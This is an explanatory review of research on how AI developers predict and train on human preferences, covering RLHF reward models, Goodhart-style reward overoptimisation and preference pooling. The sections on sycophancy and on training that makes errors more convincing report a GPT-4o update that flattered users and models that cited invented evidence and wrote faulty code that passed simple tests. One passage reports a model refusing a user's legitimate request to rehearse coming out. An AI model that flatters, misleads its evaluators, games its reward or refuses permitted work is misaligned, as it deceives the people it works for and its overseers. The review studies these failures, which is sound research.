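*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's opinion of a chatbot depends on what they were told about it. The researchers gave each of 162 people one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Each person first saw a page introducing the model they would supposedly use, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third saw an accurate page, a third saw a page for a better model than the one they got, and the rest saw a page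 for a worse one.

Everyone then worked with their model on three tasks: reproducing a picture, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials. They rated the model's usefulness and intelligence before and after the session.

Before the session, people who expected a better model than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for people who expected a worse one. The gap narrowed as they used the model but didn't close. GPT-5's scores for the quality of their work depended on the model they actually used, and the page had no significant effect on those scores.

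Morabito and colleagues then looked for what went along with a change in each person's ratings. The table shows the correlations.

| | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Rise in confidence about working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The correlations with expectations are partly unsurprising, because someone who has just reported that a model fell short of their expectations will probably also rate it lower.

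The lack of a link between the quality of the work and the change in ratings is more informative. Morabito and colleagues paired pages and models evenly, so a good model was no more likely than a bad one to have a flattering page. If people had rated the models by their work, the ratings should have risen more when the work was better. But the measure of quality was noisy. GPT-5's scores correlated with human raters' scores at only 0.30, about as well as the human raters' scores correlated with each other. With 162 people, the results are also compatible with a correlation of up to about 0.25 between quality and the change in the intelligence rating.

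Morabito and colleagues conclude that the votes behind public leaderboards partly measure expectations, which goes further than their evidence. Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard they mention, hides the models' names until people have voted, although the researchers point out that people may still recognise a model from its style. The finding applies more directly to satisfaction surveys, where people know which product they are rating. Predicting those ratings would require knowing what users had heard about the product as well as how well it works.

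### What people mean by truthfulness

People can also use the same word for different wishes. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 written answers from people in 75 countries to a question about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49% of the answers, followed by a helpful, friendly or caring manner, at 23%.

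The 49% is the share of people who mentioned truthfulness without being asked about it, in answers that averaged 40 words. Many of the others probably want it too but took it for granted, like the traveller who didn't think to rule out a ten-hour layover.

Most people who asked for truthfulness used only words such as "factual" or "accurate". Among those who explained further, some wanted the model to present all sides and let them decide. Others wanted it to rely on experts or reputable sources, and a smaller group referred to science or peer review. Some asked for knowledge even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect. Many also wanted the model to admit when it was unsure.

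Suppose a customer of the shoe shop asks a chatbot whether cushioned soles prevent injuries. One answer gives the view of most sports doctors, another sets out the arguments on both sides, and a third defends a runner who thinks the doctors are wrong. Three people who all asked for truthfulness could each prefer a different answer. Pairwise comparisons would record which answers they chose, but not what each person meant by truthfulness.

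*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised models, places preferences for factual truth, for not lying, and for consistent answers that admit uncertainty in separate groups. The distinction matters because a model can be sincere and wrong, or mislead someone using only true statements.

People disagreed about other wishes. Of the 229 people who mentioned how human a model should seem, 57% wanted it to seem human and 33% did not. Of the 162 who mentioned limits on what a model may discuss, 65% wanted such limits and 23% opposed them. Some people also attached conditions that a choice between two answers can't express, for example that a model should never sound human unless someone asks it to.

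These percentages are approximate. One researcher classified all the answers, and a second classified a tenth of them independently. Their average kappa was 0.49, so they often disagreed about which values an answer mentioned.

### Engagement and stated wants

Social media companies have mostly relied on users' behaviour instead of asking them what they want. Their ranking systems predict which posts a user will like, share or linger over, and show those first. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether users of Twitter (now X) wanted the posts this method selected.

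In February 2023, researchers collected two sets of posts for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten that the platform's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the posts in random order, without knowing which set each came from. Their questions about each post included whether they wanted to see posts like it.

Overall, users liked the engagement-based posts slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the political posts in the engagement-based set less than those in the chronological set, by 0.18 standard deviations. The engagement-based posts also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the user's political opponents or allies (0.24), and left users with a worse opinion of their opponents. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that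 people spent more time on the site with engagement-based ranking than with chronological ranking.

Milli and colleagues then made a third feed from the same posts by choosing the ten that each user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it left out posts from the user's opponents. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side and about as much towards the other side.

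Stated preferences therefore had a drawback too, but the researchers had only about twenty posts per user to choose from. A company could choose from thousands, and might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing users more of their own side.

In the lottery experiment, people's past choices predicted their later choices better than their written instructions did. On Twitter, people's behaviour poorly predicted which political posts they said they wanted. The two results are compatible because people can predictably keep choosing things they would rather not choose.

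### A user with two sets of preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a person whose choices can conflict with what they want. Its opening example is a guest at a party who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

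In the model, an impulsive self and a forward-looking self share control of what the user does. The user views posts one at a time. Each post is worth v on average to the forward-looking self while that self is interested. Viewing a post means giving up W, the value of whatever the user could be doing instead. After each post, the forward-looking self wants another with probability q. But if a post appeals to the impulsive self, which happens with probability p, the user automatically views the next one.

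The forward-looking self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. Impulse then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, each of which costs W and is worth nothing. Therefore

posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The forward-looking self also decides whether to visit, and stays away if the expected net benefit is negative. The table shows results for v = 2 and W = 1.

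| Feed | q | p | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Even more tempting | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Too tempting | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the changes double the number of posts viewed from 5 to 10. One doubles the user's benefit and the other eliminates it, but a company that measures only visit length can't tell them apart. If the company keeps making the feed more tempting, visits get longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only how tempting its posts are, the longest visits always leave the user with a net benefit of zero.

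More tempting posts can benefit the user, up to a point. Suppose they are also more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, visits get longer and the net benefit rises from 5 to 6. Beyond that, visits keep getting longer but the benefit falls, reaching zero when a visit lasts about 14 posts. A company could see good results at first and wrongly assume that they will continue.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a company that wants to make its users happy but harms them by misreading their behaviour. They show that this can happen, but not how often it does. They also assume that the forward-looking self's preferences are the person's real ones.

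### One choice, three explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that observers can't work out a person's real preferences from behaviour alone. The paper describes a person by a goal, which gives every possible action a value, and a decision rule, which turns the goal into behaviour and includes any biases and mistakes.

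Suppose the guest takes another crisp. At least three pairs of goal and decision rule explain this choice.

| Value of eating | Value of stopping | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Choose the action with the highest value |
| −1 | 0 | Choose the action with the lowest value |
| 0 | 0 | Eat the crisp, whatever the values are |

If the first explanation is right, a helpful host should refill the bowl. If the second is right, the host should take it away, and if the third is right, what the host does makes no difference to the guest.

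Watching the guest for longer doesn't help, because the same method works for everything a person does. It gives a value of 1 to the action they take in each situation and 0 to every other action. A person who always chooses the action with the highest value will then behave exactly as observed. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more watching would add no information.

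The second and third explanations seem absurd, and a scientist would normally rule them out by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it.

If a goal and a decision rule together reproduce a person's behaviour, they also describe it, so they can't be much simpler than its shortest description. Each of the three pairs in the table needs only that description and a little extra code, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

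A realistic explanation is probably longer. The guest may enjoy crisps but want to eat fewer, and give in when the bowl is close. The explanation must then include how much the distance to the bowl matters. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that realistic explanations are longer, because biases vary in strength between situations and people disagree about what counts as irrational.

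Reversing both the goal and the decision rule in even a realistic explanation of a person's behaviour leaves the behaviour the same and makes the program only slightly longer. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. These results hold for programming languages in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short, as they are in any ordinary language.

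Which of the three explanations is right matters when a model is supposed to help the guest choose better, but not when it only has to predict whether the guest will take another crisp, because all three give the same prediction. If the host asks the guest, the theorem still applies, since the answer is also behaviour. To learn anything from "I wish I had stopped", the host has to assume that people usually mean what they say.

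Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument in 2015 about what he called the "easy goal inference problem", which is to work out what a person wants given unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of what they would do in any situation. He argued that even this is hard, because it requires a model of the person's mistakes. A more accurate model of their behaviour doesn't identify the mistakes, since it reproduces them along with everything else.

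### Assumptions about human error

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and which of their choices are mistakes, and they often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone, and a machine could use them too.

A common assumption in machine learning is that people make random errors but choose better options more often than worse ones. In the usual formula, the probability of choosing an option with value U is proportional to

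exp(β × U)

where β is a positive number that is larger for people who make fewer errors. Suppose the guest chooses crisps over salad on nine evenings out of ten. The odds are 9 to 1, so β times the difference in value is ln 9, or about 2.2, and crisps come out as the better option. Because β is positive, the formula rules out someone who aims for the worst option.

The formula still gives the wrong answer if the guest habitually eats crisps and regrets it, because the formula accounts only for random errors and this one is systematic. Suppose the guest chooses salad eight times out of ten when ordering a week in advance. An observer who assumes that people make fewer mistakes when they choose in advance can conclude that the guest probably prefers salad. Without that assumption, the two sets of choices show only that the guest chooses differently in different situations.

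In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that correcting for each known bias would lead to wrong conclusions if the list missed an important one. They suggest a more general assumption, known as resource rationality, that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. Relying on a habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. On this assumption, a decision made after long thought is better evidence of what someone wants than a quick one.

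Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that this may avoid the problem found by Armstrong and Mindermann, who had considered similar ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply. We also can't confirm such an assumption from behaviour. The guest might order salad in advance only to impress a partner who sees the order, in which case the crisps better reflect what the guest wants.

### Pooling people who disagree

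Even if everyone chose perfectly, developers would still have to decide how to combine their preferences. They often use comparisons from many people to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard method ranks options by the average share of comparisons they win, a voting rule called the Borda count.

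Suppose 100 customers compare three versions of the shoe page. A has the countdown clock, B is plain, and C is B with blurred photographs. Sixty customers like the clock and rank the pages A, B, C. The other forty dislike the clock so much that they rank the pages B, C, A.

| | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Page B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
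| Page C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

B gets the highest score, even though 60 of the 100 customers prefer A to B. Without C, which everyone thinks is worse than B, A would have won by 60 to 40.

The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two options, and a reward model that can give each option any score. In practice, the result would also depend on which pairs people compared. If few people had compared B with C, A might still have won.

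Choosing B isn't necessarily a mistake, since no customer ranks it last. But a high score doesn't mean most customers prefer the page.

Pooling people's comparisons can also favour the majority too much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users have high incomes and don't want to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If the chatbot is trained with a reward model based on users' comparisons, it learns to leave the grants out. Suppose 80% of students each lose 1 point of benefit from seeing the information, while the other 20% each gain 20. Including it would benefit students by 3.2 points on average (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1), but 80% of the comparisons would favour leaving it out.

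The comparisons don't show how much anyone gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such data, however much there is. The same difficulty made the average and the vote disagree about the shoe page in the first section.

Researchers have proposed estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that developers can see where people's standards differ. They tested this on comparisons in which some people had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but only 53% when the two sets were combined. The drop correctly indicated that the judgements depended on something missing from the data. Developers would still have to decide whose standard to follow.

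### Considered preferences as the target

These problems are reasons to aim for people's considered preferences, meaning what they would want after informed reflection. A host with this aim can move the bowl of crisps, and a shop can remove a clock that customers would resent if they knew it restarted every night.

Considered preferences also matter when a product changes what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives the example of YouTube recommendations that turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. Recommending more of the same music then satisfies a preference that the earlier recommendations helped create. Kanwal and Tran argue that designers should consider how their systems change people's preferences and whether people would endorse those changes on reflection.

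The main difficulty is that nobody can observe what a person would want after ideal reflection, and the answer may depend on how the person reflects. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even when the numbers are equivalent. The order of survey questions also affects the answers. After a difficult choice, people often come to value what they chose more and what they rejected less. If a chatbot guides someone's reflection, its questions could influence the preference it is supposed to discover.

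Reflective equilibrium is a well-known account of reflection in which a person adjusts their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Armstrong and Mindermann object that it is underdefined and disputed. They cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, in a puzzle related to the reversals in the lottery experiment. Some participants changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. It isn't clear whether these participants had discovered their considered preference or had only been persuaded.

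Reflection may not make people more generous either. Twitter users who said which posts they wanted still kept the ones hostile to their political opponents. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate.

These difficulties are smaller when people lack only one fact. The shoe shop could tell a random half of its visitors that the clock restarts every night, then compare their choices with those of the other half. This would show what informed customers choose, though not what they would choose after long reflection. A similar test could not settle whether a chatbot should seem human, because people could know all the facts and still disagree.

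### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences, even considered ones. Their starting point is that a preference ranks two options without including the reason. Suppose two customers both prefer the page without the clock, one because she dislikes being rushed and the other because he finds the movement distracting. A new page with a small, still notice claiming that only two pairs are left would annoy her but not him. A model that knew only their earlier choices couldn't predict this difference.

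They also argue that some options can't be ranked against each other. In their example, someone chooses between staying in a democracy, where they face a serious risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. If the two were equal, a slightly higher income in one country should decide it, but for many people it wouldn't. A single score can't represent this, because it always makes one option better or the two equal.

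Preferences also change over time and differ between situations, so it is unclear which ones a system should satisfy. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that the usual training methods rely on comparisons collected at a single point in time, which don't update as users and the world change.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each system should instead follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should do what a good assistant would do. On this view, someone who compares two medical answers for a developer is usually judging which is the better medical answer, not which one they would enjoy reading. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept learning from preferences in narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values against one another, presumably including choosing the colour of a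 button.

One advantage of the proposal is that a standard can include reasons. A rule that a shop must not invent deadlines covers the clock, the notice about the last two pairs and tricks nobody has thought of yet. The proposal could also protect the students who need to hear about Pell Grants, since a good college adviser would mention them even if most students found the information dull.

However, people would still have to agree on the standards, which could be hard. In the answers that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale collected, some people wanted strict limits on what a model may discuss, while others called such limits censorship. Negotiators would have to settle these disagreements, and if they did so by voting, they would face the problem of pooling again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer methods based on agreement, which could give more weight to a minority's serious objections. They present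 the whole proposal as a direction for research, not as a decisive argument.

Standards also need interpretation, and models checking answers against OpenAI's specification often interpreted it differently. A general rule can fail the person it is meant to protect. One person in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's data described a model that refused to help them practise coming out to a transphobic parent. A standard for a good assistant would have to specify when a user's request overrides a rule, and the people negotiating the standard would disagree about that too.

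## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy predicted preferences?

Developers use predicted human preferences to train models as well as to test them. Prediction errors matter more in training, because training reinforces the highest-scoring outputs, including those whose scores are too high.

### From comparisons to a score

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers train a reward model on these choices, then use its scores to train the assistant.

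A reward model is a language model with an added output that gives a single number. Its training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. These probabilities come from the formula used earlier for crisps and salad, with β set to 1.

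For each recorded choice, the training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the chosen answer. If the reward model put A one point ahead, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the total loss, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to those of rejected ones. When people disagree about a pair, the lead that minimizes the loss depends on how they split. If 70% choose A, that lead is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. Only differences between scores affect the loss, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

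A reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences, can fit even its own training data only roughly. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small, older reward model and 160,800 human choices from its training data. The model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the pairs. Some of the human labels were probably doubtful, because GPT-4 Turbo's choices also differed from people's on many of the same pairs. But the reward model had faults too. It scored eloquent text 0.81 points higher than other text with the same listed features, and rewriting answers in a more positive tone made its errors more likely.

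### From a score to a new assistant

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which doesn't change the assistant. The assistant generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one.

In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning method, the assistant generates several answers to a prompt, and each answer gets a score. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the method subtracts their average, 3, from each score and divides the results by the scores' standard deviation, 1.87, which gives −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. It then adjusts the assistant to make the fourth answer more likely and the first two less likely, and repeats this process over thousands of prompts.

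Developers often limit how far the assistant can move from its starting point. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of

ln(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

over the answers that the new assistant gives. It is 0 if nothing has changed. If the new assistant always gives an answer that the old one gave once in 100 times, it is ln 100, or 4.6.

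Suppose training maximises the average score minus λ times the KL divergence from the original model, where the developer chooses λ. In the optimal model, each answer's probability is its original probability times exp(score / λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7 when λ = 1 and by about 150 when λ = 0.2.

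### Why selection exposes a predictor's errors

A reward model can be almost perfect on ordinary answers and still select bad ones. Suppose one in a thousand answers is terrible but gets the top score, and the model ranks all the others correctly. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain a terrible answer, so the model ranks at least 99.8% of pairs correctly. If it selects the highest-scoring of ten answers, it will select a terrible one about 1% of the time. With 1,000 answers, this rises to 63%, the chance that at least one of them is terrible.

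This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses several ways this can happen, two of which matter most here.

One is ordinary noise. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, an answer's true quality is expected to differ from the average by the reliability from the first section times the amount its score does. With a reliability of 0.8, an answer that scores 3 points above average is expected to be 2.4 points better than average. The score overstates the answer's quality, but choosing a higher-scoring answer still gives a better one on average. Noise of this kind therefore can't explain why quality sometimes falls.

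Quality can fall when selection produces answers unlike those in the training data. Suppose the shoe shop's chatbot usually writes between 50 and 300 words, and within this range customers prefer longer answers. A reward model that learns "longer is better" will rank every training pair correctly. An assistant trained on its scores may then answer a question about shoelaces in 2,000 words, which is longer than any customer wants. Gao and his co-authors at OpenAI had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

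### How much optimisation helps

Gao and colleagues measured this effect, which they called overoptimisation. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "true" scores. They trained smaller reward models to predict which answers the large model scored higher, optimised against the smaller models, and measured how the true scores changed.

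They expressed the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the original model and the optimised one. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the true reward followed

true reward = d(a − bd)

where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the reward model. The reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. The table shows an invented case with a = 1 and b = 0.1.

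| d | Answers to choose from (n) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | About 150 | 1.6 |
| 3 | About 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | About 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 10 | About 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 |

The reward peaks at d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10, but nobody could generate enough answers to reach either point. The largest n in the experiments was 60,000, which gives a d of about 3.2. With a worse reward model, the peak comes earlier. If b were 0.25, the reward would peak at d = 2, which takes only about 150 answers.

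The best fit for reinforcement learning was d(a − b ln d). Both the gains and the losses came at larger values of d than with best-of-n selection, so the same value of d doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in the two methods.

Larger reward models had smaller values of b. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely did better than chance. A larger assistant gained less from optimisation but overoptimised by about the same amount. Penalising KL divergence worked much like stopping training early. It didn't produce a better true score at any given distance, though this finding may depend on the training settings.

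Developers can skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found overoptimisation with this approach too. The formula that describes overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the true reward. Correcting for answer length during training did not solve the problem.

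The 2022 results included no clear rule for how the gains depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such answers is on average about σ√(2 ln N) above the mean when N is large. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M different answers, so even a perfect method can't use it to find anything better than the best of those. A KL divergence of K similarly allows roughly the best of eᴷ answers. They prove that

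gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the data's cap from 3.9σ to 5.4σ, so a thousand times as much data gives at most 38% more improvement. The formula also suggests that developers should let K grow only about as fast as the logarithm of M. A larger K adds a risk of overoptimisation without allowing a larger gain.

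To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The peak true reward grew roughly as predicted, far more slowly than M or √M. For the smallest reward model, however, a curve based on ln M fitted almost as well as one based on √(ln M), and slightly better when the comparisons were noisy. Every dataset also had 300 comparisons per prompt, so the number of prompts rose from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may have come from more varied prompts.

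Both studies that used a large reward model as the standard measured how far a small model departs from it. They couldn't measure how far the large model itself departs from what people want, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge as their main limitation. The best evidence on that comes from studies of sycophancy.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The best-known case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon shared examples of the updated model praising bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

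In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback in an update to the model. In a second post the following month, it added that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated evaluations and A/B tests had looked good before the release, but OpenAI had gone ahead even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

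This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company didn't publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes. The account fits the evidence on feeds in the previous section, which showed that a change can raise the measured response while making users worse off.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined whether people's comparisons generally teach models to flatter, and looked for the cause in three places. They counted agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim called for correction or qualification. A language model classified each answer on a scale from a strong challenge to an explicit endorsement. Its judgment of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers for 92% of 299 answers.

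They started with three sets of comparisons in which people chose between two answers. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the other.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

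The preference for agreement was weak and often strongest when the user was right, but it sometimes persisted when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena, a 3-point advantage in HH-RLHF, and a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But training can amplify even a weak preference. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the comparisons in which agreeableness differed. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that to a lead of 0.36 points. Suppose a reward model learns this lead, an assistant starts out equally likely to agree or disagree with a false claim, and nothing else affects the score. With λ = 0.2, fully optimising the training objective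 would produce an assistant that agrees 86% of the time. Real answers differ in many other ways, and a good reward model would penalise falsehood, so this calculation shows only that training can turn a small bias into a large one. The researchers didn't train any models on the three datasets to test whether this happens.

They did train models with another possible source of sycophancy, a model judge with a rubric. From a list of 3,602 values, they picked 20 because they seemed likely to make a judge reward sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. A second rubric for each value rewarded its opposite.

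Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 1,000 steps with each rubric. On average, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the rubrics rewarded the values, 36.9% when they rewarded the opposite values, and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The gap between the values and their opposites was small, but it appeared for all 20 values and grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3.0 at step 1,000, so longer training might have widened it further. When the researchers chose 20 values at random, some led to more inappropriate agreement than their opposites and others led to less. The danger therefore comes from how particular rubrics define a good answer, which developers can check before training.

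The largest effect came from putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, which required no training. This raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models, with increases from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. Information about a person can help a model predict what they will say, but here it also made models more likely to agree with that person's mistakes. The users were synthetic and the messages were designed to invite agreement, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

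### Training that makes errors more convincing

People can also approve of an answer because its errors are harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct.

Training made people more likely to approve of the outputs, but it didn't make the outputs correct more often. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for answers to questions and 18 points for programs. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read.

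The models gave misleading answers although nobody had told them to. If evaluators overlook some errors, training that rewards their approval will favour answers with those errors over answers with obvious ones. The size of the effect depends on the test conditions, since people with more time would have caught more mistakes. But a reward model that predicted these evaluators' verdicts perfectly would have rewarded the same misleading answers.

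### Is understanding what people want part of the solution?

The AI alignment problem is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Some researchers think language models have already solved part of it by learning what people want. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, gives a careful version of this argument. He addresses it to three people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its warnings about advanced AI: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. It has five premises:

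1. Part of the problem is to specify human values, which means producing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as an ordinary person would. Making a system pursue what the function rates highly is a separate part.
2. The three people at MIRI expected both parts to be hard, and thought specification was hard mainly because human values are complex.
3. GPT-4 can largely perform the function's job. It gives reasonable answers to moral questions and usually does what people mean, not only what they literally say.
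4. Its judgements are available for use. A system that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent, but developers can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and use the answer.
5. A function about as good as human judgement is good enough.

Barnett concludes that specifying human values is easier than MIRI suggested, and that MIRI's researchers should therefore consider alignment somewhat easier than they once did. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that specification is completely solved.

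The second premise led to much of the dispute. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building. The wisher doesn't specify that she should be alive and unhurt, so a genie could grant the wish by throwing her out. Barnett takes such stories as evidence that MIRI expected specification to be hard. He also cites a 2017 talk in which Soares treated choosing the right objective and making a system pursue it as two separate concerns.

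Yudkowsky disagrees with this reading. In a note later added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he says he never argued that a superintelligent machine would struggle to predict human values. His point was that the complexity of those values affects how much one has to put into the machine's own goals.

The main objection to the argument as a whole is that a system can know what people want without acting on it. Barnett agrees, but replies that an explicit function would still make the remaining task easier, because developers would only have to make a system pursue what the function rates highly, instead of giving it every human value separately. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* gives a different reason for optimism, that even AI systems with other goals would probably pursue them by seeking legal rights and trading with people.

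Barnett's reply about an explicit function leads to a second objection. A powerful system that tries to maximise the function's output will search for outcomes the function rates too highly, as in the experiments on overoptimisation. A model that judges familiar situations correctly may misjudge the strange ones such a search would find.

Barnett answers that this requires more than MIRI's earlier arguments did. Yudkowsky's essay describes the difficulty as capturing all the judgements a person would make, and ordinary people can make those. Barnett adds that GPT-4 already handles many moral subtleties nearly as well as people do, and that later models should avoid most of the mistakes it still makes.

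Some critics also object that human values are people's considered preferences, not the ones they state now. Barnett regards satisfying considered preferences as an ideal to aim for, not the minimum needed to avoid human extinction.

### Which premises the experiments test

The experiments on prediction are mainly relevant to the third premise, and they support a modest version of it. Models predict preferences well where nearly everyone would agree. In the grading-scale study by Li and colleagues, for example, the average model and human scores on moral choices agreed closely. Recognising that someone's mother should leave a burning building alive is even easier.

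Models do worse when success depends on requirements that a particular person didn't state. In Liu and colleagues' coding tasks, models often missed such requirements, partly because they hadn't investigated the project. These results limit how far Barnett's premise extends but don't refute it, because the premise concerns ordinary human judgement, and another person given the same short instruction would also have missed some requirements.

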